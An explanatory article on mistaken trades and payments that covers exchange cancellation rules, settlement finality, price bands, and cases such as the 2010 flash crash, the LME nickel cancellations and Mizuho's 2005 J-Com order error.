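# Large payments and trades made by mistake, and which of them were undone

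## What does it mean to undo a mistaken trade or payment?

A mistaken trade or payment is an order or transfer that differs from what the person or firm behind it intended. A trader may type two extra zeros, or a clerk may pay the wrong company. In finance, a fat-finger error is a slip like these that gives an order or payment the wrong size, price, unit or recipient. Software can also send mistaken orders that nobody typed.

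Some firms have lost hundreds of millions of dollars to a single error, while others have mistakenly sent out billions and recovered the money by the next day. Much of the difference comes from how far along the order or payment was when someone noticed the mistake, and who could stop it then. Each way of undoing a mistake has its own reversal window, the time between the mistake and the last moment when that method still works.

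### Kinds of error

Regulators define trading errors broadly. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation report by the international association of securities regulators, covers both mistakes by market users and malfunctions of trading systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave a more detailed list in its *Order Exempting Certain Error Correction Transactions From Rule 611 of Regulation NMS* (2007), which exempts certain error-correcting trades from a rule that protects the best quoted prices. The list includes a wrong price, number of shares, security or account, a purchase entered as a sale, and the failure of a communication system.

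The simplest mistakes are size and price errors, such as an order for too many shares or at a price far from the market. In a unit error, someone enters the right digits in the wrong unit or field, such as pence as pounds or the number of shares in the price box. A recipient error sends the correct sum to the wrong account. A duplication error sends a correct order or payment twice. Runaway software keeps generating orders, each of which may look ordinary.

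A limit on order size will catch an order for 10,000 shares that should have been for 100, but not a payment of the right amount sent to the wrong account, or a duplicate, which looks the same as the original. A program can also send thousands of small orders that are each under the limit.

A bad decision does not count as an error here. ICMA, a trade association for the bond markets, recommends that trading platforms cancel trades, if at all, only for incorrect execution, such as an order with too many zeroes, and never for "a poor trading decision". A trader who has lost money on a position has a motive to call it a slip, so for its own exemption the SEC asked for objective facts showing the error and records of those facts.

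### A share order, from entry to settlement

An investor gives an order to a broker, who sends it to an exchange. *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, a guide from DTCC, the company that clears and settles most US share trades, describes the steps from there to the final delivery of shares. Until the broker sends the order, the investor can withdraw it and the broker can refuse it. The market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires US brokers to have controls that reject orders outside appropriate price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

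Brokers set the limits themselves, and some set them badly. *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, describes firms whose limits made no sense for their business and firms that left whole types of order out of their price checks. Some checks are hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and others are soft blocks, which hold it until an employee reviews it and decides whether to release it. FINRA commends firms that make staff write down the reasons for their decisions.

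The exchange's own computers can still catch the error after that. Nearly all the markets that answered IOSCO's survey had some preventive measure, such as price limits beyond which the system rejects an order. If an order isn't matched immediately, it waits in the exchange's order book, where the sender can normally withdraw it.

That freedom ends at execution, when the exchange matches a buy order with a sell order and the trade becomes binding on both sides. If its rules allow, the exchange may still correct the trade's price or cancel the trade, which traders call busting it. The two sides may also agree to drop it. Agreement is the normal route in Toronto. TSX's *Erroneous Trade & Trade Amendment Policy* requires both parties to consent or ask the regulator for help, but the exchange can act alone when a technical problem has substantially impaired trading. Some exchanges prefer to let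 errors stand. IOSCO's reasons for this are that other traders need to know their trades will hold, and that a firm has more reason to be careful if it must live with its mistakes.

The next step is clearing, which reconciles trades and establishes what each firm must deliver or pay. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a subsidiary of DTCC, clears trades in US shares. Its *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026) says that it receives trade data every day from more than 50 trading venues. Once NSCC validates a trade, it guarantees completion and becomes the counterparty to both sides, so the seller's broker now owes it shares and the buyer's broker owes it money. It then nets each firm's purchases and sales of a given share that day into a single position, so a mistaken sale no longer appears separately.

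DTCC notes that the guarantee protects each side against the other's default. It does not help a firm that never meant to trade. The firm also cannot escape the trade by failing to deliver, because NSCC carries the undelivered position into the next day's netting and demands an extra deposit of 5 to 100 percent of the position's market value, depending on how many business days have passed.

Settlement is the exchange of the securities for the money. In the United States it usually takes place one business day after the trade, or T+1. FINRA's *Understanding Settlement Cycles* gives the example of shares sold on a Tuesday, which settle on Wednesday. A transfer is final once the system's rules no longer allow anyone to revoke it, and this happens at different times for the two sides. For the seller's broker, delivery is final once the shares have left its account at the central depository and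 arrived in the account of the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). For the buyer's broker, it is final later, once it is clear that the broker has paid NSCC or owes it nothing. Both transfers are final after the day's money settlement. A firm that notices its mistake after that has to persuade the other side to undo the trade, go to court or trade again.

### A bank payment, from instruction to finality

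A bank transfer begins with a payment order, the payer's instruction to a bank. That bank may send its own order to another bank, and so on until the recipient's bank credits the recipient. The payer has less control over the transfer at each step. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a section of the state's commercial code, defines these steps.

The payer can cancel an order before the bank accepts it, if the notice passes any agreed security check and gives the bank a reasonable chance to act. After acceptance, the payer needs the bank's agreement unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without it. A bank in the middle of the chain usually accepts an order by sending the payment on. If it has done so, it must also cancel its own order to the next bank.

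Even if the recipient's bank agrees to cancel a payment order it has already accepted, the cancellation takes effect only if the order carried out an unauthorised instruction or the sender made one of three mistakes: it paid twice, paid someone with no right to the money, or paid more than the recipient was due. Payment systems cannot widen this list through their own rules. Once the order is cancelled, the recipient's bank can reclaim the money from the recipient as far as the law of mistake and restitution permits. Restitution is the legal claim to recover money that the recipient has no right to keep. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a sender whose bank agrees to cancel an order after accepting it owes that bank its resulting losses and expenses, including legal fees, even if the cancellation fails.

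Banks call a request to return a completed payment a recall. It is only a request because the banks have usually settled with each other by then. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, a payment between banks in Australia is final and irrevocable when the central bank simultaneously debits the paying bank's account and credits the receiving bank's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), when a payment goes through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, the receiving bank is paid when a Federal Reserve Bank credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first.

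A court can order someone to repay a transfer long after it became final. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines final settlement as irrevocable and unconditional, and as "a legally defined moment". Finality protects the transfer between the banks, but whether the recipient may keep the money is a separate legal question.

### The ways a mistake can end

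People say a firm "got its money back" or "reversed the trade" to describe events that have little in common in law or in cost.

| Outcome | Who acts | What becomes of the original trade or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before execution | The sender, a bank, a broker or an exchange's filter | It never takes place |
| Cancelled by the exchange | The exchange | Both sides treat it as never made |
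| Reversed by the ledger keeper | The institution whose books hold the entry | An opposite entry removes it |
| Returned voluntarily | The recipient, often after a recall | It stands, and a new transfer brings the money or shares back |
| Recovered in court | A judge, at the request of the party that erred | It stands, and the recipient must repay |
| Compensated by a third party | An exchange, an insurer or another firm | It stands, and someone else covers some or all of the loss |
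| Closed by buy-back | The party that erred | It stands, and a new trade ends the position |
| Lost | Nobody | It stands, and the party that erred bears the cost |

One mistake can end in several of these ways at once. An exchange may cancel the worst-priced part of a trade while the firm buys back the rest, or a court may award half of a loss.

The institution that keeps the ledger can reverse an entry quickly because the recipient doesn't have to make a new decision, but it can do so only on its own books and under its own rules. NSCC, for example, may take back a credit in the services it does not guarantee, such as mutual-fund order processing, if the payment behind the credit fails to arrive. If it does not do this before settlement, it may debit the firm on the next settlement day. For the share trades it guarantees, a seller's broker that has delivered the shares and is not itself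 in default gets paid even if the buyer's broker fails to pay.

A buy-back ends the position without undoing the trade. A firm that has sold too many shares buys the surplus back at the market price and no longer owes them to anyone. The original buyers keep the mistaken price, and the firm bears the difference. Brokers do this routinely on a small scale. According to the SEC, a broker that has mishandled a customer's order typically enters a new trade on the terms the customer wanted, though the price may have moved by then. This corrects the mistake for the customer, and the broker records the cost in an error account, its ledger for such trades.

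Firms also compensate one another in cash. A draft industry standard described by the National Law Review (2019) would have them pay directly or adjust the brokerage fee. The draft discouraged compensation through a sale and a repurchase on different terms, because such paired trades mislead other investors about prices and volume.

### Nominal amount and net loss

News reports of an error usually lead with its nominal amount, the face value of the mistaken order or transfer. The amount that changed hands may be much smaller. Buyers may have taken only part of an order before someone withdrew the rest, and a customer whose bank credited too much may have taken out only a little of the money. The net loss is what the party that made the error lost after every cancellation, return, award and buy-back, and it is often smaller still.

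Suppose a broker means to sell 100 shares for a customer at the market price of $50, for $5,000, but mistakenly sells 10,000 shares at $5. The buyers owe $50,000 for shares worth $500,000, and the broker must deliver 9,900 shares that the customer never asked it to sell. This example ignores fees and assumes that every share sells at $5, though on a real exchange some would sell for more because the order would meet the highest bids first.

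If the exchange cancels the whole trade and the price has not moved in the meantime, the broker can sell 100 shares at $50 as planned and loses nothing.

An exchange might instead let the trade stand and correct its price to $50, but the size would still be wrong. The broker would have sold 9,900 surplus shares at $50 each, and if the price rose to $55 before it bought them back, it would lose 9,900 × $5 = $49,500.

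If the exchange does not help, the broker has received only $5 a share. Buying back the surplus at $55 costs it 9,900 × ($55 − $5) = $495,000. It must also make up the difference between $5 and $50 on the 100 shares the customer wanted to sell, which adds 100 × ($50 − $5) = $4,500. The net loss is $499,500, and it would grow by $9,900 for each dollar above $55 that the broker had to pay per share. If the broker had withdrawn the order after buyers had taken 4,000 shares, the surplus would have been 3,900 shares and the loss $199,500.

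The full loss is almost ten times the $50,000 face value of the order. The nominal amount of a mistake is usually larger than the loss, but it is smaller when shares are sold at far too low a price, because the loss depends on what the shares cost to replace. With a mistaken payment, the payer cannot lose more than it sent, apart from interest and legal costs.

Famous cases are a selected sample of all such errors, known to the public because they were very large, moved a market or ended in court. An order that a filter rejects does not make the news, and a bank that gets a duplicate payment back the same afternoon has little reason to announce it. IOSCO accepted that an exchange might publish neither the challenge to a trade nor the trade's cancellation if the effect on trading would be trivial. When the US securities industry's trade association asked the SEC for its exemption, it gave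 only a vague estimate, that error-correcting trades were likely to be few compared with the total. Well-known cases therefore cannot show what share of mistakes firms undo, and they probably leave out most of those that were easy to undo.

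## When will an exchange cancel a mistaken trade?

Cancellation is the simplest remedy for a firm that has traded by mistake, because nobody has to recover money or shares. US stock exchanges can cancel a trade under their clearly erroneous rules if its price is too far from a reference price. These rules are nearly identical across exchanges. The *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of the exchange IEX is typical, and the Texas Stock Exchange used much of the same wording in a July 2026 notice (TXSE, 2026).

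Since October 2022 the exchanges have used the rule mainly for trades before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m. Eastern Time. Between those hours, automatic price limits prevent most badly priced trades, and nearly every trade that goes through stands.

### Asking for a cancellation

Only a member of the exchange, meaning a firm with the right to trade there, can ask for a review, so an investor who makes a mistake has to go through a broker. The request must reach the exchange in writing within 30 minutes of the trade. It must give the time, the security, the price, the number of shares, whether the firm bought or sold, and the facts that make the trade look like an error. The exchange then notifies the other side, generally within 30 minutes, and may ask either party for evidence.

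If another exchange passed the order on to IEX, that exchange generally gets an extra 30 minutes to file a request. An official may also accept a request up to an hour after the trade if the price differed from the reference price by more than three times the usual threshold. Exchange officers can also open a review without a request.

The reference price is normally the price of the last sale on any US market immediately before the disputed trade. The official can choose another price if, for example, news or extreme volatility has made that sale a poor guide. Under IEX's rule, the official can only cancel the trade, if its price is far enough from the reference price, or let it stand. There is no option in between, such as correcting the price. The ruling generally comes within 30 minutes of the complaint, and never later than the start of regular trading the next day.

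Either side then has 30 minutes to appeal. The appeal panel consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and two people from member firms unconnected to the parties. It usually decides the same day, and a firm that appeals and loses pays $500. Nobody can appeal when several exchanges have ruled jointly on so many trades that the market needs an immediate answer. The parties can still take their dispute to arbitration, but they cannot ignore a ruling. FINRA's *11891. General*, part of the corresponding rules for brokers' off-exchange trades, treats refusing to carry out a final decision as misconduct.

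### A test of price, not intention

IEX defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the security. In practice, the exchange decides based on the price. If a clerk sells 10,000 shares instead of 100, the error in size is obvious, but the exchange will not cancel the sale if the order is filled close to the last price. An exchange can also cancel a sale that the seller intended, if the price was low enough.

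The SEC (2010) justified this from the other party's point of view. Exchanges had traditionally taken the extreme step of breaking a trade only when its price was so far from the market that both parties should have suspected a mistake. A buyer can see a strange price but cannot know what the seller meant to type. Outside regular hours, when a dispute involves fewer than five securities, an IEX official may also consider other circumstances, such as news about the company, a recent trading halt or a system malfunction, but IEX does not list the sender's intention among them.

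In 2010 the thresholds during regular hours were 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. They were twice as high before the opening and after the close, and IEX still uses those higher figures of 20%, 10% and 6% in those sessions. When a disturbance hits many stocks within five minutes, the thresholds are instead 10% for five to 19 stocks and 30% for 20 or more.

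Suppose a trader types the wrong ticker symbol and sells 10,000 shares of a stock that last traded at $40. The order fills at the highest bids first, then at lower ones. Under a 5% threshold, or $2, the exchange cancels the sales at $38 or less. Under a 30% threshold, or $12, it cancels only those at $28 or less. The table also includes 10%, IEX's current threshold for a single $40 stock before the open and after the close.

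| Sale price | Shares sold | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $39.50 | 2,000 | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| $38.50 | 3,000 | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| $38.00 | 2,000 | Cancelled | Stands | Stands |
| $33.00 | 2,000 | Cancelled | Cancelled | Stands |
| $27.00 | 1,000 | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Loss if the firm buys back the rest at $40 | | $5,500 | $9,500 | $23,500 |

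If the exchange cancelled no trades, the firm would lose $36,500. The same typing error costs the firm more than four times as much under the 30% threshold as under the 5% one. The firm can't control which threshold applies, because that depends on whether 19 other stocks are in trouble at the same time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some stocks had no buyers left, and orders were filled at stub quotes. Market makers post these absurd prices to meet a duty to quote, and never expect to trade at them. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

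As the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed that every exchange would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The chair of the SEC said later that month that the cancellations had affected 286 securities. FOW's summary of the regulators' later report gives a total of more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Several options exchanges cancelled some of their own trades the next day.

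For a stock that had been at $40, the cut-off was $16. Someone who sold at $16 got the shares back, but someone who had sold at $17 a moment earlier did not. FOW notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. Many market participants interviewed by regulators objected to the high cut-off and to how the exchanges had chosen it, according to an extract from the regulators' report in *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010).

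The exchanges had followed their rules. For an event in five or more securities, the rules required a price to be off by at least 10% before an exchange could cancel the trade, but they let the exchanges choose a higher threshold. Traders could not know in advance that it would be 60%. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that the announcement was delayed that day because the exchanges needed time to agree on a percentage.

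In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that took away much of this freedom. They introduced the fixed 30% threshold for events involving 20 or more stocks and kept the 10% threshold for events involving five to 19. Exchanges could no longer depart from the thresholds because of "extraordinary market conditions", and could do so for a system failure only if the failure was their own. A trading firm's faulty software did not count, so exchanges could not use it as a reason to depart from the thresholds when Knight Capital's software went wrong in 2012.

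The Investment Company Institute, the trade association for US funds, pointed out that a trader who stood to gain from the 30% threshold could try to trigger it by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation and watch how the new thresholds worked.

### The case against cancelling

One objection, which IOSCO also noted, is that cancellation rewards carelessness. In the example above, the 5% threshold spares the firm $31,000 of a $36,500 loss. The most destructive orders also get the most relief, because they push the price furthest. In 2010, Wellington, an asset manager, urged the SEC to reserve cancellation for extraordinary circumstances and to look for ways to prevent erroneous trades.

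Defenders of the rule can answer that the firm still bears any loss inside the threshold, like an insurance deductible, so it gets no help with a mistake that leaves the price close to the market. They can add that a buyer who pays a cent for a $40 share has had fair warning that something is wrong. This defense works well for everyday mistakes, which stay expensive for the firm, but less well for rare and enormous ones, where the exchange removes most of the loss. For those, the incentive to be careful has to come from elsewhere, such as the order limits that US law requires brokers to maintain.

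Cancellation can also hurt firms that did nothing wrong. Suppose a trading firm buys 1,000 of the mistakenly sold shares at $37.50 and sells 1,000 on another exchange at $38.50, for a profit of $1,000. The first exchange cancels the purchase because $37.50 is more than 5% below $40, but the sale at $38.50 stands. The firm now owes 1,000 shares it does not have. If the price has returned to $40, buying them costs $1,500 more than the firm received for them.

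The trading firms GETCO and Knight, the broker Newedge and the asset manager BlackRock raised this danger when they wrote to the SEC in 2010. They wanted exchanges to correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. If the exchange in the example had moved the purchase price to $38, the trading firm would have kept its shares and made $500. The firm that sold the shares by mistake would have done less well, because it would have received only a slightly better price for them.

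The risk of cancellation affects traders even when no exchange cancels a trade. GETCO argued that in a volatile market some firms stop trading until they know what they own, just when others most need someone to trade with. In their report on the flash crash, quoted in Benzinga's *sec report lessons learned from the flash crash*, regulators also said that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to offer to buy and sell.

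The firms disagreed about how to create more certainty. Newedge proposed "no-bust" zones, price ranges in which a trade would always stand. BlackRock and another commenter objected that exchanges could still choose the reference price in some cases, which would make fixed percentages much less useful. BATS replied that the last sale is sometimes the wrong reference price. Knight preferred general principles to numbers, especially for rarely traded stocks and those with fresh news. A purely numerical rule might cancel legitimate trades after a company announces bad results, when its shares can fall 10% between one trade and the next.

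### Price bands replace most cancellations

GETCO also suggested copying the price limits that futures exchanges used, which it said would practically eliminate clearly erroneous trades. US stock exchanges introduced their version, the limit up-limit down plan, in 2013. The plan sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading venues must prevent trades outside that band. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses.

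For the next nine years the two systems overlapped, and an exchange could cancel a trade that the bands had allowed. The exchanges wanted to end this. In approving the change, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) made it the norm that a trade inside the bands during regular hours stands. The order left a few exceptions:

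- The security is not covered by the plan, as with rights and warrants, or no bands were available at the time.
- A fault at the exchange let a trade through outside the bands or after the stock's main exchange had halted trading.
- The reference price behind the bands was itself wrong, for instance after a stock split or a bad first trade in a newly listed share.

None of these exceptions covers a mistake by the firm that sent the order. If a firm sells the wrong stock at 11 a.m., the bands may stop part of its order, but whatever it sold inside them stays sold. The firm can no longer get those trades cancelled by arguing that the price was 5% off. In the 2010 debate, the side that favored preventing bad trades and making completed trades certain to stand has largely prevailed, at least for the hours when most trading happens. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* reviewed the bands'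 performance and found no need to recalibrate them.

### Trading overnight

Some US exchanges are now open for more hours outside the regular session. *23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that five of them launched overnight trading on 6 December 2026, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time. Few people trade then. Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to an analysis cited in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). With fewer bids waiting, a mistaken sale is likely to push the price down further than the same sale would at noon.

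The exchanges have therefore added price bands for the night, which the SEC approved in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). These bands stay fixed as the market moves. The stock's main exchange takes two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and sets the limits 20% below the lower price and 20% above the higher one. If a stock closed at $40 and last traded at $42, it can trade overnight between $32 and $50.40. For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 away from its reference price, which gives low-priced stocks a much wider band in percentage terms. Trading does not pause automatically when a stock hits a limit, but the main exchange can halt the stock, which then stays halted for the rest of the night.

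The overnight bands have not replaced cancellation as the daytime bands have. Nasdaq applies its clearly erroneous rule at night and keeps staff on duty to handle requests, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). For trades away from the exchanges, FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets a 10% threshold outside normal hours for a stock priced around $40. At that threshold, a sale at $35 could be cancelled even though it is inside the overnight band.

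Nasdaq also tries to stop errors before they become trades. At night it accepts only limit orders, which state the worst price the sender will take. It rejects an order if its limit is beyond the best price on offer by more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater. This catches a misplaced decimal point in the price, but not an order with a sensible price and the wrong number of shares.

### Options, futures and Europe

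Exchanges in other markets often correct the price of a mistaken trade, which the four firms sought but did not get for US shares. An option can go for hours without trading, so US options exchanges compare a disputed price with a theoretical value, usually taken from the best quotes just before the trade. They often adjust the price, but cancel the trade if the new price would be worse than the limit on a customer's order. Goldman Sachs depended on these rules after it sent mistaken options orders in 2013. In futures, CME, the largest US exchange group, lets a trade stand if its price is within a set range around the market price. If the price is outside that range, CME can move it to the edge of the range or cancel the trade.

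European Union law requires exchanges to be able to cancel, vary or correct trades in exceptional cases, but the exchanges write the detailed rules. Practice elsewhere varies. In 2005, the Tokyo exchange let Mizuho Securities' mistaken order in J-Com shares stand. Many trades in Europe take place directly between a bank and an investor, without an exchange. The two sides then rely on a mistrade rule in their own trading terms, which typically gives either of them a fixed time to cancel a mispriced trade.

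### BNP Paribas and Armin S.

The French bank BNP Paribas missed such a deadline by more than a week. On Friday 4 December 2015, it sold a German trader, known publicly as Armin S., 3,000 units of a structured product, a security whose value a bank ties to other assets. The trader paid €108.80 per unit, or €326,400 in all. BNP later said each unit was worth €54,312, or about €163 million in all. The trader's software had picked the security because of the gap between its buying and selling prices.

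The mistrade rule allowed either side to cancel a trade of more than €20,000 until 11 a.m. on the next trading day, which was Monday 7 December. BNP did not try to cancel until 15 December, after it had reconfirmed the sale at the original price. The *Financial Times* reported in 2018, based on internal documents, that the bank had failed to record any of its German trades in structured products between 2 and 9 December, an estimated 8,500. A deadline a day or two later would not have helped, because BNP's records did not yet contain the trade.

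Armin S. says BNP relied on protections in general law, which do not depend on the mistrade deadline. The bank refused to deliver the securities, and he sued. He first claimed only €1 million, in Frankfurt in May 2017, to limit his legal costs, hoping that a win would oblige BNP to pay the rest. In September 2018, with a French time limit approaching, he filed a €152 million claim in France. The Frankfurt court ruled in February 2019 that Germany was the wrong place to bring the case. It did not settle whether BNP had to honour the trade, and the outcome of the French claim remains unclear.

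### Nickel: cancelling trades that were not errors

The price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) more than doubled within hours on the morning of 8 March 2022. The exchange suspended the market and cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, even though buyers and sellers had meant to make them at those prices. The LME argued that the market had become disorderly and that the losses could have brought down several of its members.

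Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, and Jane Street, a trading firm, had sold nickel that morning and sued over the profits they lost. The High Court in London rejected their claims in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. The judges asked whether the exchange had acted lawfully and rationally under its own rules, which gave it broad discretion, rather than whether they would have cancelled the trades themselves. A trader on an exchange with such rules can lose a profitable trade even if neither side made a mistake.

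## Why did Mizuho's J-Com order stand, and who paid for it?

On 8 December 2005, the brokerage Mizuho Securities mistakenly offered to sell 610,000 shares in J-Com, a staffing company that had issued only 14,500. The trades stood because the Tokyo Stock Exchange, unlike the London Metal Exchange in 2022, had no rule for cancelling even obvious mistakes. Mizuho lost ¥40.7 billion, about $340 million at the time.

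Mizuho then spent almost ten years trying to recover the money from the exchange. The fullest account of the error comes from the Tokyo High Court's 2013 judgment, which Sumida translates into German, with a commentary, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*. SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a seminar paper from a Japanese software-law institute, gives more of the timings and the court's calculations.

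### From 9:27 to 9:37

J-Com listed its shares that morning on Mothers, the exchange's market for young companies. The offering price was ¥610,000 a share. Demand was strong, and by 9:20 the exchange was displaying a bid of ¥672,000, but no shares had traded because there were so few sellers.

A Mizuho customer wanted to sell one share at ¥610,000. At 9:27:56 an employee swapped the two numbers and entered 610,000 shares at ¥1. The screen showed the warning "Beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice to ignore it. The warning appeared from time to time, a Mizuho spokesman said in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005). A limit on the order's total value would not have caught the error, because the intended and mistaken orders both came to ¥610,000.

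Staff at the exchange noticed the problem at about 9:28. The stock had started trading earlier than they expected, so they looked up the individual orders and found that Mizuho's was far above the 5,000 units their guidelines treated as abnormal. At about the same time, a colleague of the Mizuho employee saw it too and sent an instruction to cancel at 9:29:21. By then Mizuho had sold 1,822 shares. The exchange's computer replied that the order was complete with that number sold, although the order was for 610,000. Mizuho tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it, without success.

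The exchange telephoned Mizuho at 9:29:46 but gave the wrong stock code. It called back with the right one at 9:30:39, and again at 9:32:39, when a Mizuho employee said someone was probably dealing with the order. Exchange staff kept expecting Mizuho to cancel the order. When one of them suggested halting trading in J-Com, others objected that this would deprive investors of the chance to trade. Mizuho had sold 14,696 shares by 9:31:29, more than J-Com had issued, and 43,535 by 9:33:25, three times the number issued.

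In a call that began at 9:35:25, Mizuho told the exchange that it could not cancel the order, and the exchange replied that cancelling was in principle Mizuho's job. Meanwhile, another Mizuho employee tried to buy the shares, but an order limit on Mizuho's system, which had let the sale through, blocked the purchase. The employee bought 500 shares at 9:35:43 and then moved to an exchange-supplied terminal that had no order limit. The last of the sell order disappeared at 9:37:17. Eight seconds later, an exchange manager came to the phone to announce a halt, learned that the order was gone, and hung up.

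### Why the cancellation failed

Shares in Tokyo can normally trade only within a daily price band. A newly listed share has no band until its first trade, so the exchange's system accepted Mizuho's offer to sell at ¥1. The order was matched with waiting bids, the first trade took place at ¥672,000, and the system set a band of ¥100,000 on either side of that price. The Tokyo Stock Exchange later explained that its rules then treated the unsold shares as if Mizuho had offered them at ¥572,000, the bottom of the band. Nobody bought J-Com shares for ¥1, contrary to some reports.

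To cancel an order, the system first had to find it. In February 2000, before the system went live, a test exposed a different problem with cancellations, and the developer, Fujitsu, added a check to the search. The check looked for a marker on orders that, like Mizuho's, had turned an excess of buyers into an excess of sellers at the opening and had been moved by the system to the edge of the band. The search continued only if the marker was there; otherwise it stopped, and the system treated the order as complete. Another part of the program erased the marker once the opening trades were done. Mizuho's instruction to cancel arrived after that, so the system treated the order as complete while continuing to sell the shares.

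The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for giving the wrong price in its cancellation, but on the night of 11 December it admitted the software fault and apologised. If the first attempt to cancel had worked, Mizuho would have needed to find only 1,822 shares. At its eventual average loss per share, those shares would have cost Mizuho about ¥520 million.

### Cash in place of shares

Mizuho had sold 609,999 shares by mistake, not counting the customer's one share. It had bought 467,688 of them itself, and those sales cancelled out. Other investors had bought the remaining 142,311, almost ten times as many as J-Com had issued. Mizuho bought about 45,000 more in the market, where speculators who had guessed what was happening had pushed the price to the day's ceiling of ¥772,000. It could not deliver the rest by the settlement date, 13 December, because those shares did not exist.

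The exchange's clearing house, Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, could change the terms of settlement in an emergency, such as a natural disaster or a shortage of share certificates. It had never done so before, according to Nihon Keizai Shimbun's *TSE Mulls Emergency Steps To Prevent Turmoil After Mizuho Sec Blunder* (2005) and the newspaper's later reports. On 12 December it changed the terms for J-Com, according to the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors And Concerned Parties* (2005). Mizuho had to pay ¥912,000 in cash in place of each missing share, a price given in Wright's Euromoney article *Japan*. It was Japan's first cash settlement in 55 years.

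This solved the delivery problem without cancelling any trades. Someone who bought at ¥572,000 made ¥340,000 a share and received ¥140,000 more per share than anyone could have got by selling that day.

According to the High Court's figures, Mizuho received ¥349.1 billion for the shares, most of it from its own purchases. It paid ¥301.3 billion to buy shares back and ¥88.6 billion in the cash settlement. Its loss was therefore ¥40.74 billion, or about ¥286,000 for each share it sold to someone else.

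The cash settlement covered 97,118 shares at ¥912,000 each. Nihon Keizai Shimbun reported a slightly lower number of shares, "just over 96,000". If Mizuho sold them all at the ¥572,000 floor, it lost about ¥33 billion on them. Some market insiders had expected the clearing house to choose either the day's closing price of ¥772,000 or the price that each buyer had paid. At ¥772,000, Mizuho would have lost ¥13.6 billion less. Refunding what the buyers had paid would have saved it about ¥33 billion, nearly as much as if the exchange had cancelled those trades.

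### The brokers who gave up their profits

Much of Mizuho's loss was profit for other brokers. Kaoru Yosano, the minister for financial services, said that taking advantage of the error was "not a beautiful story". Within a week, six brokerages had agreed to give up ¥16.8 billion, according to The Japan Times' *Brokers pushed to give up Mizuho blunder plunder* (2005).

By the deadline of 10 February 2006, 50 firms had offered a total of ¥20.92 billion, according to the Japan Securities Dealers Association's *誤発注の再発防止に向けた適切な受発注管理のあり方等について* (2006), a report on preventing mistaken orders. UBS offered ¥12 billion, more than half of the total. Credit Suisse First Boston offered ¥3.3 billion and two firms in the Nikko Cordial group offered ¥1.1 billion, according to The Japan Times' *Brokers to give up J-Com spoils* (2006).

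The association put the money into a new fund for market infrastructure, including work to prevent large system failures and to keep trading going in an emergency. None of the money was meant for Mizuho, although it would have covered just over half of the loss.

The association did not ask individual investors to give up their profits, and contributions from brokers were voluntary. Finextra's *Securities firms give up Mizuho windfalls* cites a *Financial Times* report that about 98 investors had profited and that those who refused to pay had kept ¥19 billion. The ¥19 billion appears to be Mizuho's loss minus the sum offered, so it is a rough estimate at best. Smaller brokers complained that they had broken no law. UBS said its Tokyo branch had stopped buying once it noticed it had bought more shares than J-Com had issued, and that the exchange should have suspended trading.

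### Mizuho v. Tokyo Stock Exchange

The exchange's rules let members claim damages from it only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. Mizuho sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion in October 2006, arguing that the exchange should have carried out the cancellation and halted trading. Sumida calls this the first Japanese case about an exchange's liability.

The Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion in December 2009. Two weeks later the exchange paid ¥13.2 billion, including interest, to avoid enforcement of the judgment, according to a notice published by Mondo Visione (2013). Both sides appealed.

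The High Court ruled in July 2013 that the exchange owed its members a system that could cancel orders, and that it had failed to provide one. But the judges did not consider the software fault gross negligence, because that would have required the exchange to have been able to foresee and avoid the harm easily. The system had run for more than five years without this problem, which arose only when several conditions coincided. Expert witnesses disagreed about how easy the fault was to find, and the judges were wary of hindsight because Mizuho's experts had written their opinions after the cause was known.

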